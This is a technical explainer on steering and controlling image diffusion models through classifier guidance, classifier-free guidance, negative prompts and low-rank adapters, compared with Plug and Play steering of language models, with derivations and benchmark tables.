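# Guidance, concept sliders and concept erasure in image diffusion models, compared with activation steering in language models

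## How diffusion models make images, and what it means to steer a model

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it in many small steps. The user types a prompt, and the model produces an image that roughly matches it. Researchers built most of the early methods for controlling this process on Stable Diffusion, which was released with public weights in 2022.

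A prompt gives only coarse control. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, point out that a small change in wording often alters the whole layout of an image, and that words are a poor way to set a continuous property such as a person's age. Prompts also don't protect a developer who wants to prevent the model from producing nudity or imitating a living painter. From 2021 on, researchers developed ways to push a model toward or away from a chosen concept without retraining it from scratch. Guidance does this during generation, while concept sliders and concept erasure make small changes to the model's weights. Over the same years, other researchers steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. All of this work uses "concept" loosely to mean an object class, an artist's style, an attribute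 such as age, or nudity in general.

### Adding noise, and learning to predict it

Training starts from finished images and ruins them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) in 1,000 steps. At step t they shrink the image slightly and add noise of variance βₜ, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Nobody has to run these steps one after another, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step directly:

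xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is freshly sampled noise of the same size, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. On this schedule, the image at step 500 is about 0.28 times the clean image plus 0.96 times the noise. By step 1,000, the factor on the clean image has fallen to about 0.006, so the image is almost pure noise.

The network takes the noisy image and the step number as input and outputs an estimate of the noise. The usual symbol for this noise prediction is ε_θ(xₜ, t), where θ stands for the weights. In each round of training, the program picks an image and a step at random, mixes in noise by the formula above, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

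L = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

This loss simplifies a bound on the likelihood of the data by dropping the different weights that the bound gives to different steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, dropping the weights improved Ho and colleagues' FID from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

### Sampling step by step

Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the program that calls the network over and over, starts from pure noise and computes each slightly cleaner image from the one before:

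xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

At each step, the network predicts all the noise in the image, but the sampler subtracts only a small fraction of it (Lu, 2026). On the schedule above, that fraction is about 0.02 at the first sampling step and about 0.01 halfway through. The sampler then rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise z of size σₜ. The network makes its next prediction from this new image.

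A finished picture is the sum of many predictions. The original sampler needed 1,000 of them, though *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported good results with as few as 25. Anyone who can alter the prediction can do so at every step, and small changes add up.

### Why a noise prediction is a rescaled, negated score

The score is the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image. It is a vector with the same dimensions as the image, and it points in the direction where a small change raises that probability fastest. The noise prediction, multiplied by a negative factor, is an estimate of the score.

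Suppose first that the clean image x₀ is known. Then xₜ follows a Gaussian distribution around √ᾱₜ · x₀ with variance 1 − ᾱₜ, and up to a constant its log probability is

−‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ)).

The gradient of the log density of xₜ given x₀, taken with respect to xₜ, is −(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀)/(1 − ᾱₜ). By the noising formula, xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀ equals √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, so the gradient is −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ).

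During sampling, of course, x₀ is unknown, and many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The score of the noisy image is the average of the gradients for all of them, each weighted by how probable that clean image is given xₜ. A network trained on squared error also outputs an average, namely the average noise given xₜ. Putting the two together gives

∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ).

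Dhariwal and Nichol use the relation in this form. Lu derives it from Tweedie's formula, which estimates the mean of a Gaussian from a noisy observation, and writes it for the noise vector itself, though strictly it holds for the average noise. Intuitively, the minus sign is there because adding noise leads away from plausible images, so the opposite direction leads back toward them.

Nearly every formula for steering a diffusion model rests on this relation, because multiplying probabilities adds scores. To favour images that fit a concept, one can multiply the model's probability for each image by a factor that increases with how well the image fits. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the score changes by a vector g and the noise prediction changes by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) · g. Reversing the sign of g steers away from the concept.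 The methods differ considerably in how they obtain g.

### Latents, text and cross-attention

Making repeated predictions on full-size images takes a lot of compute. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest models of this kind often took 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time. The paper's method first trains an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. With a compression factor of 8 per side, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Noising, training and sampling all happen on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end of sampling. The formulas stay the same with the latent in place of the image, and "noisy image" usually refers to noisy latents as well.

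Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model with three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), a U-Net that predicts the noise, and the decoder. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists the U-Net at about 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million. A U-Net's layers first shrink the grid and then enlarge it again, so the output has the same shape as the input. Direct connections link layers of equal size.

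The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

Each position in the image grid has a query, which is a row of Q. Each prompt token has a key of length d and a value, which are the matching rows of K and V. The layer compares a position's query with every key, and the softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values, so a patch where a car is forming can draw mostly on the token "car". With a prompt c, the noise prediction becomes ε_θ(xₜ, c, t).

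The model also draws on knowledge of cars outside its cross-attention layers. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar images of a car, one made from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention, in which image positions draw on one another, contributed features of the car in both images, while cross-attention contributed only when the word was in the prompt. They call cross-attention a "gateway to the prompt". An edit that stops cross-attention from responding to a word may leave the rest of the network able to draw the object, in which case the object has not been fully erased from the model.

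Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have since replaced the U-Net in image generators. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes transformers trained on flow or diffusion objectives as the dominant approach. In flow matching, the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image x₀ and the noise ε, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, for t from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀ instead of the noise. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, treat velocity as the standard target but argue for predicting the clean data in certain high-dimensional latent spaces.

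The new target makes little difference to steering. Since ε = xₜ + (1 − t) · v, a velocity can be converted into a noise prediction, and a change to one into a change to the other. The new architecture is a bigger obstacle. Many of these transformers process text and image tokens together in the same attention layers, with no separate cross-attention. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) concludes that many techniques designed for U-Nets, especially those that rely on separate cross-attention, do not carry over effectively. Results on Stable Diffusion's older U-Net design may therefore not apply to these transformers.

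### A concept as a direction

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than diffusion models. Word embeddings represent each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that differences between these vectors carry meaning. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen", provided the three input words are excluded, as they are in the standard test. Without that rule, the nearest word is often one of the inputs, so the arithmetic is only approximate. Still, the difference between "man" and "woman" is similar enough to the difference between other such pairs to serve as a direction that can be added to the vectors of other words.

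Researchers then found directions of this kind in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion. A GAN turns one random vector, its latent, into an image in a single pass. Moving the latent in a suitable direction changes one attribute, such as a face's age, and leaves much of the rest unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues review several ways of finding these directions, including principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. In StyleGAN, a GAN known for its faces, even single units control details that are hard to put into words. A diffusion model has no equally convenient place to look for directions, because its starting noise is as large as the image or latent it produces and the network runs many times on changing inputs. Some studies found meaningful directions in the middle layers of the U-Net, but most methods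 for diffusion models put the direction somewhere else.

### Output, activations or weights

Steering can act on the model's output at each step, on its activations, or on its weights. Guidance acts on the output. The sampler alters each noise prediction before using it, and the network itself doesn't change. This normally requires extra computation at every step, and whoever runs the sampler can leave it out. Other controls outside the network can also be easy to remove. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public.

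A push on the activations acts inside the network. After a layer computes a vector for each token or image position, the program adds another vector to it, and all later layers use the result. If the added vector is fixed, it is called a steering vector, and most of the language-model work used this form. The weights do not change here either, and a user who controls the code can again remove the push.

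A change to the weights stays in the model file and takes effect with any ordinary sampler. That was the main argument for erasure by fine-tuning: Gandikota and colleagues wrote that it makes the weights safe to distribute. Retraining every weight for every concept would be wasteful, however, and many methods train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it for language models, and others soon used it for image models. They freeze a layer's weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and train only a small addition to it:

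W = W₀ + αBA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, while an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Subtracting the product BA from a merged matrix restores the original.

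The factor α sets the adapter's strength. Hu and colleagues scale the product by α/r and leave α fixed, since tuning it has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. In *Concept Sliders*, α multiplies the product directly, and the user changes it during generation. Setting α to zero switches the adapter off, a larger value strengthens the effect, and a negative value reverses it.

When the adapter has rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for an input x the layer adds α(a · x)b to its usual output. This shifts the activations in the direction b by an amount that depends on the input. A steering vector makes a similar shift, but by the same amount for every input. Editing weights and adding vectors can therefore be more alike than they look, and the first question about the image and language methods is whether they share their mathematics as well as their vocabulary.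 The second question, about erasure, is whether an edit that stops a model from producing a concept on request has removed what the model had learned or only blocked the usual way of reaching it.

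## Classifier guidance: steering with a second network's gradient

Steering a diffusion model during sampling requires a vector g that points toward images fitting the concept, and an image classifier can supply one. A classifier gives an image a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, and the gradient of one label's log probability shows how to change every pixel to make that label more likely. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol used this gradient to guide models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, and called the method classifier guidance.

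Drawing a GAN's latents from a narrower range gives better but less varied images. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted a similar control for diffusion models, which had none. They tried adding less noise at each sampling step and, separately, scaling up the score, but both changes produced blurry images.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). In the same paper, they multiplied the model's distribution by a second function, which they treated as a small perturbation to each denoising step, and used this to clean up noisy images and fill in missing regions. In 2020 Yang Song and colleagues used a classifier to generate CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class. Dhariwal and Nichol credit both papers. They added a demonstration on ImageNet at much higher resolution and studied what happens when the sampler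 multiplies the gradient by a number above 1.

### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

An unguided sampler draws each slightly cleaner image xₜ from a Gaussian distribution p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) with mean μ and covariance Σ. The guided sampler should also take the label y into account. By Bayes' rule,

p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) = p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) / p(y | xₜ₊₁).

The noisier image xₜ₊₁ is just xₜ with fresh noise on top, so it holds no information about the label that xₜ lacks, and p(y | xₜ, xₜ₊₁) equals p(y | xₜ). The denominator doesn't depend on xₜ and only rescales the result. This leaves

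p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, y) ∝ p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁) · p(y | xₜ).

The diffusion model provides the first factor and the classifier the second. Sampling from the product exactly is impractical, because the classifier is a neural network with no simple formula. But if the denoising steps are short, Σ is small and xₜ almost always lands close to μ. Over such a short distance, a straight line is a good approximation to the classifier's log probability. The first-order Taylor expansion around μ is

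log p(y | xₜ) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (xₜ − μ)ᵀg,

where g is the gradient of log p(y | xₜ) at xₜ = μ. Adding the second term to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

−½(xₜ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(xₜ − μ) + (xₜ − μ)ᵀg = −½(xₜ − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(xₜ − μ − Σg) + ½gᵀΣg.

The last term is a constant. The rest is the log density of a Gaussian with the same covariance as before and a new mean, μ + Σg. Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the shift by a guidance scale s, so the sampler draws xₜ from a Gaussian with mean

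μ + sΣ∇log p(y | xₜ).

At every step, then, the program runs the diffusion network to get μ and Σ, runs the classifier and backpropagates through it to get the gradient, shifts the mean, and draws the next image. (The published algorithm takes the gradient at the current noisy image instead of at μ. When steps are short, the two points are close together.)

Some samplers add no fresh noise, in which case Σ is zero and the shift disappears. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol use the general rule for adding a vector to the score, with the classifier's gradient as the vector:

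ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇log p(y | xₜ)

This agrees closely with the first version. Using ε̂ in the ordinary sampling formula shifts the mean by βₜg/√(1 − βₜ). If Σ is βₜ times the identity matrix and βₜ never exceeds 0.02, this shift differs from Σg by at most about 1 percent.

### Why the classifier needs noisy training images

For most of the sampling process, the classifier's input is largely noise. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained their own classifiers on images with the same kinds of noise used to train the diffusion model. Each classifier is the downsampling half of a U-Net, with a final layer that outputs the label probabilities.

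Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured what goes wrong when the classifier is trained only on clean images. They trained the same small network twice to recognise the label "female" in photographs of celebrities, once on clean images and once on noisy ones. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the 400 noising steps had passed. On their schedule, the image at that point is still about 0.88 times the clean image plus 0.48 times the noise, so most of the face is still there. The network's gradients also changed sharply from one step to the next, so they can't steer the image steadily.

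One remedy is to give the classifier an estimate of the finished image, which the sampler can compute from the noise prediction at any step. This restored most of the accuracy in Vaeth and colleagues' test, but the gradients remained less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier. Averaging the gradients over many steps closed much of the remaining gap. Using the estimate also takes far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. Without such fixes, a developer needs a new classifier for each diffusion model's noise schedule and for each new set of labels.

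### What a scale above 1 does

Bayes' rule implies a scale of 1 for the classifier's gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol found that this scale failed with an unconditional model, one trained without labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 percent for the requested class, but they did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100 percent. For the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the images at scale 10 were far more convincing than those at scale 1.

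Multiplying the classifier's gradient, ∇log p(y | x), by a scale s gives the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ, so the scale raises the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 for "corgi" and another 0.5, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.8 at scale 1 and by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, at scale 10. A larger scale therefore sharpens the label distribution and concentrates sampling on images that the classifier labels with high confidence. This account is only approximate. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that scales other than 1 do not in general correspond to a valid probability density.

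To measure the effect, Dhariwal and Nichol relied mainly on FID, the Fréchet Inception distance. It uses Inception-V3, an image classifier whose later layers turn an image into a vector of features. The evaluator computes these vectors for real images and for a large number of generated ones (usually 50,000), fits a Gaussian to each set, and calculates

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

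where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID rises when the images look wrong and also when they are too much alike. Two further measures separate these faults. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. High precision means realistic images, and high recall means varied ones.

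These are the results on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. The conditional model also receives the label as an input.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
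| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the unconditional model, a scale of 1 was worse than no guidance at all, while a scale of 10 brought it close to the unguided conditional model. The conditional model did best at scale 1. At scale 10 its images were even more realistic, but recall fell to half its unguided value and FID got worse. Ho and Salimans (2022) show in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that, in theory, guiding a conditional model at scale w is equivalent to guiding an unconditional one at w + 1. In practice, training with the labels helped a good deal.

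The FID of 4.59 compares with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN on ImageNet at the time. At 512×512 pixels, guidance lowered the diffusion model's FID from 23.24 to 7.72, compared with 8.43 for BigGAN-deep. The guided models also had higher recall than the GAN, 0.52 against 0.28 at the smaller size. These 2021 records did not last. At 128×128, Ho and Salimans soon reported an FID of 2.43, compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97.

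### Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) had described a close counterpart for language models in December 2019, about a year and a half earlier. The method steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 without changing its weights. It starts from the same product, p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x), where x is now a text and a is an attribute such as a topic or a positive tone.

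The idea and the name come from image generation. Dathathri and colleagues credit *Plug & Play Generative Networks* by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016). Jason Yosinski is an author of both papers. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly updated an image by adding three terms: a step toward realistic images in general, computed with a denoising network; a step along a classifier's gradient; and a little random noise. A guided diffusion sampler combines the same three terms, but it also works through a fixed sequence of noise levels. Changing pixels directly gave poor results, so in their best versions Nguyen and colleagues changed the features that a generator network turns into an image.

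Text makes it even harder to move the output directly, because there is no such thing as a slightly changed word. Dathathri and colleagues move the model's activations. When GPT-2 chooses the next token, its attention layers consult keys and values that they stored for all the earlier tokens. Call this store Hₜ. Before each new token, the program starts with a change ΔHₜ of zero and updates it by

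ΔHₜ ← ΔHₜ + α · ∇log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ) / ‖∇log p(a | Hₜ + ΔHₜ)‖^γ,

where the gradient is with respect to ΔHₜ, α is the step size, and γ controls how far the rule evens out large and small gradients. The program repeats the update 3 to 10 times, runs GPT-2 on the altered store and samples a token. Then it does the same for the next token.

The attribute model p(a | x) can be very simple. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used a bag of words, which is just a list of words associated with, say, science or religion. The log probability of the topic is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

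log p(a | x) = log Σᵢ pₜ₊₁(wᵢ)

The word-list method has no trained parameters. It also made related words outside the list more likely, presumably because the activations that favour "laws" and "research" also favour other scientific vocabulary. For sentiment, a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute was trained on film reviews. Its input is the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text. The random choice of a token is not differentiable, so GPT-2 received an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, in place of the next token.

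Nine annotators compared four variants without knowing which had produced which text. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

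For topics, the gradient produced most of the improvement and reduced fluency only slightly. For sentiment, generating several texts and letting the classifier pick the best worked about as well as using the gradient alone, and the texts were much more fluent. Combining the two methods worked clearly better than either alone. The combination roughly matched CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that its developers had trained to follow such attributes. In direct comparisons, annotators judged 56.0 percent of the steered texts to be on topic, compared with 50.0 percent for CTRL, and 70.0 percent to have the right sentiment, compared with 76.7 percent for CTRL.

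Dathathri and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and followed its negative gradient, which pushes the text away from toxicity. With prompts that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent. With three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10 to 6 percent and from 12 to 4 percent for two of them, but rose from 8 to 10 percent for the third.

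### How the two methods compare

Both methods follow the gradient of a log probability and leave the generator's weights unchanged. Classifier guidance computes the gradient with respect to the noisy image, so it passes only through the classifier. The sampler adds this gradient to the predicted mean of the next image, and the diffusion model's activations change only because its next input has changed. The language method computes the gradient with respect to stored activations, so the gradient has to pass back through the language model, and the update changes those activations directly.

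The two methods therefore need most of their compute at different stages. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier for 256×256 images took 46 days of GPU time to train, on top of 916 for the diffusion model. Using it adds fairly little computation, since it has 54 million parameters and the diffusion model has 554 million. Dathathri and colleagues' classifier took almost no compute to train, because its inputs are features that GPT-2 has already computed. It also needed no equivalent of training on noisy images, because the beginning of a text is still ordinary text. But their method is slow during generation, since it runs several forward and backward passes through the whole language model for every token. Later work on steering vectors avoids this by computing a direction once and reusing it.

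### The objection that the gradient only fools the classifier

Following a classifier's gradient can raise the classifier's confidence without necessarily changing what the image depicts. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier confidently wrong, and images altered this way are called adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2016 that following a classifier's gradient without a good model of realistic images leads to "fooling" examples, which score highly but are unrecognisable to people. Dhariwal and Nichol's result at scale 1 looks like a mild case of this problem, since the classifier had 50 percent confidence in the class even though the images did not show it.

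They report raising the scale tenfold in experiments without getting adversarial examples, and the images at scale 10 matched their labels better. The diffusion model probably helps, since every denoising step pulls the image back toward realistic ones.

Dathathri and colleagues faced the same problem and added two safeguards. The first penalizes updates that move the next-token probabilities away from the original ones. The second samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered ones. Even so, when the step size was too large, GPT-2 tended to repeat words from the list. One text about a pizza restaurant, steered toward the topic of space, ended by repeating the word "space". That text satisfies the bag-of-words objective but is hardly about space, so the human ratings are better evidence that the method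 usually changes the content.

Ho and Salimans extended the objection to evaluation with FID, which itself depends on an image classifier. A sampler that follows another classifier's gradient might improve its FID partly by exploiting weaknesses that the two classifiers share, which would make FID a less reliable measure of how the images look. Kawar and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss, so good accuracy on noisy images doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

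Kawar and colleagues responded by training a better classifier. They altered each noisy training image to fool the classifier, stopping as soon as it made a mistake, and then trained it to give the right label. At 128×128 pixels this improved FID only slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85, and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. People saw a larger difference, and most raters with a preference chose the new classifier's image in 61.5 percent of 200 pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5 percent. So part of the ordinary classifier's gradient probably went into changes that did little for the visible content, and FID barely reflected this.

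Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They steered sampling with the difference between the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the label, and obtained a similar trade of diversity for fidelity. This shows that the trade does not require a classifier's gradient, though it leaves open how much of Dhariwal and Nichol's improvement was real.

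## Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Ho and Salimans's method, classifier-free guidance, runs the diffusion model twice on the same noisy image at every step, once with the label or prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes the method as a standard component of the best current diffusion and flow-matching models.

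### From a classifier's gradient to a difference of predictions

By Bayes' rule, p(c | xₜ) = p(xₜ | c) · p(c) / p(xₜ), where c is the label or prompt. The factor p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

∇log p(c | xₜ) = ∇log p(xₜ | c) − ∇log p(xₜ)

The gradient that a classifier would supply is therefore a difference between two scores, and a diffusion model already estimates scores. Write ε_cond for the noise prediction with the prompt and ε_uncond for the one without it. Since the noise prediction is the score multiplied by −√(1 − ᾱₜ),

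∇log p(c | xₜ) ≈ −(ε_cond − ε_uncond) / √(1 − ᾱₜ).

Ho and Salimans start from a conditional model and add the classifier's gradient with a weight w. In terms of noise, this means subtracting w√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇log p(c | xₜ) from ε_cond, which gives

ε̂ = (1 + w)ε_cond − w · ε_uncond.

Many later papers start from the unconditional prediction instead:

ε̂ = ε_uncond + α(ε_cond − ε_uncond)

The two formulas are identical if α = 1 + w. When the guidance scale α is 0, the prompt has no effect. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and anything larger extrapolates beyond it. Papers don't always make clear which convention they use, so a strength of w = 2 in one paper may be the same setting as a scale of α = 3 in another.

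In a toy example where an image has only two numbers, the model might predict the noise (0.2, 0.1) without the prompt and (0.5, 0.0) with it. The difference is (0.3, −0.1). At α = 3, the sampler uses (0.2, 0.1) + 3 × (0.3, −0.1) = (1.1, −0.2). Ho and Salimans's form with w = 2 gives the same result: 3 × (0.5, 0.0) − 2 × (0.2, 0.1) = (1.1, −0.2).

One network can learn to predict noise both with and without a label. During training, the program replaces the label with a special "no label" input in a random share of the examples. Ho and Salimans found that shares of 10 and 20 percent worked about equally well and 50 percent worked worse, so predicting without a label seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity. For a text-to-image model, the "no label" input is usually an empty prompt.

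The derivation assumes exact scores, which a trained network doesn't provide. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between two network outputs is in general not the gradient of any classifier. In their view, this answers the objection that guidance only fools a classifier. It also means that Bayes' rule motivates the formula but doesn't strictly justify it. Classifiers obtained by inverting a generative model are often worse than ones trained directly, so experiments were needed to find out whether the implicit classifier would steer well.

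### Results across guidance strengths

Ho and Salimans trained models on ImageNet and measured FID and the Inception score. The Inception score uses the same image classifier as FID. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. These are some of their results, with 256 sampling steps for the larger images and labels dropped 10 percent of the time for the smaller ones:

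| w | α | FID, 64×64 | Inception score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improved both the Inception score and FID. With more guidance, the Inception score kept rising but FID got much worse, because the images became more typical of their class and less varied. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans warn that the loss of variety could matter in deployed models if it affects groups that are already rare in the training data.

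Classifier-free guidance has a smaller lead over classifier guidance than its best FID suggests, because running the diffusion model twice per step takes more computation than running it once with a small classifier. With 128 steps, which take about as much computation as 256 steps of Dhariwal and Nichol's sampler, its best FID at 128×128 was 3.02, slightly worse than their 2.97. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no classifier and can guide a text-to-image model with any prompt.

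### Why exaggerating the difference helps

If a model had learned the images of each class perfectly, conditional sampling would already be correct and guidance would only distort it. Li, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied what goes wrong without guidance. Starting from the same noise, their model produced similar images for different labels. The generated classes were too much alike, with a lower FID between two of them than between the same two classes in the training data. Guidance moved the generated classes further apart.

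To explain this, they studied the simplest possible denoiser, a linear one. It uses only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images, as if the images followed a Gaussian distribution. At noise level σ, it keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of the noisy image's deviation from the mean along each principal direction, where λ is the variance of the data in that direction. Let S_c be the matrix that does this for the class and S_u the one for all images. The guidance added to the score is then exactly

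(w/σ²) · [(S_c − S_u)(x − μ_c) + (I − S_u)(μ_c − μ_u)].

The second term is a mean shift. At high noise S_u is close to zero, so the term points from the mean of all images toward the mean of the class. It is the same for every image at a given noise level, so it makes images more typical of their class and more alike. The first term depends on the image. S_c − S_u has positive eigenvalues in directions where the class varies more than images in general, and guidance amplifies whatever the image has in those directions. Where the eigenvalues are negative, guidance suppresses features that are common in the whole dataset but not in the class. Li and colleagues call these two parts the positive and negative contrastive components. For the class "tench", a fish, the positive component strengthened the common pattern of a person holding the fish.

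They then applied each component to EDM, a real diffusion model for 64×64 images. At high and moderate noise, the mean shift alone produced nearly the same images as full guidance. Even adding it once to the starting noise, with no guidance afterward, improved quality. The contrastive components had a smaller effect, but they preserved more of each image's layout and worked over a wider range of strengths. Like the mean shift, a steering vector in a language model is usually a difference between two means.

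The linear account fails at low noise. EDM's noise level falls from 80 to nearly 0 during sampling, and its denoiser behaves almost linearly only down to about 4. Below that, real guidance sharpens local details without changing the layout, while the linear version has different effects. Li and colleagues partly reproduced the sharpening by recomputing the contrastive directions for each noisy image, but they describe this as a heuristic that doesn't always match real guidance. Their main evidence comes from class labels, so it is less clear how well the account applies to text prompts.

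Other theoretical work is more favourable to guidance. *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance* (ICLR 2026) concludes that guidance overshoots the mean and shrinks the variance in low dimensions, but reproduces the correct distribution in high enough dimensions. Images have many pixels but probably vary along far fewer directions, which may be why overshoot and shrinkage still appear in practice.

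### Negative prompts

The same difference can push away from a concept. A negative scale does this directly: in the toy example, α = −1 gives (0.2, 0.1) − (0.3, −0.1) = (−0.1, 0.2), on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction from the prompt. Users usually want to follow one prompt and avoid another, however. According to *VSF* (2025), a paper on negative guidance for fast image generators, the community found that it could put a description of the unwanted content where the empty prompt normally goes:

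ε̂ = ε_neg + α(ε_pos − ε_neg)

This second description is called the negative prompt, and most interfaces for Stable Diffusion have a box for it. The rule requires no retraining and no more computation than ordinary guidance.

A fixed scale is a crude way to avoid something. To sample images that lack a concept c, one should multiply the model's distribution by 1 − p(c | x), the probability that the concept is absent. The gradient of the logarithm of this factor is

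∇log(1 − p(c | x)) = −[p(c | x) / (1 − p(c | x))] · ∇log p(c | x).

So the right strength depends on the image. If the probability that the concept is present is 90 percent, the factor in brackets is 9, and if it is 1 percent, the factor is about 0.01. A fixed scale pushes equally hard in both cases. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that standard negative prompting completely fails to sample the intended distribution in a one-dimensional test, and proposes a scale that changes during sampling. On Stable Diffusion, this scale dropped to zero when the negative prompt was unrelated to the main prompt.

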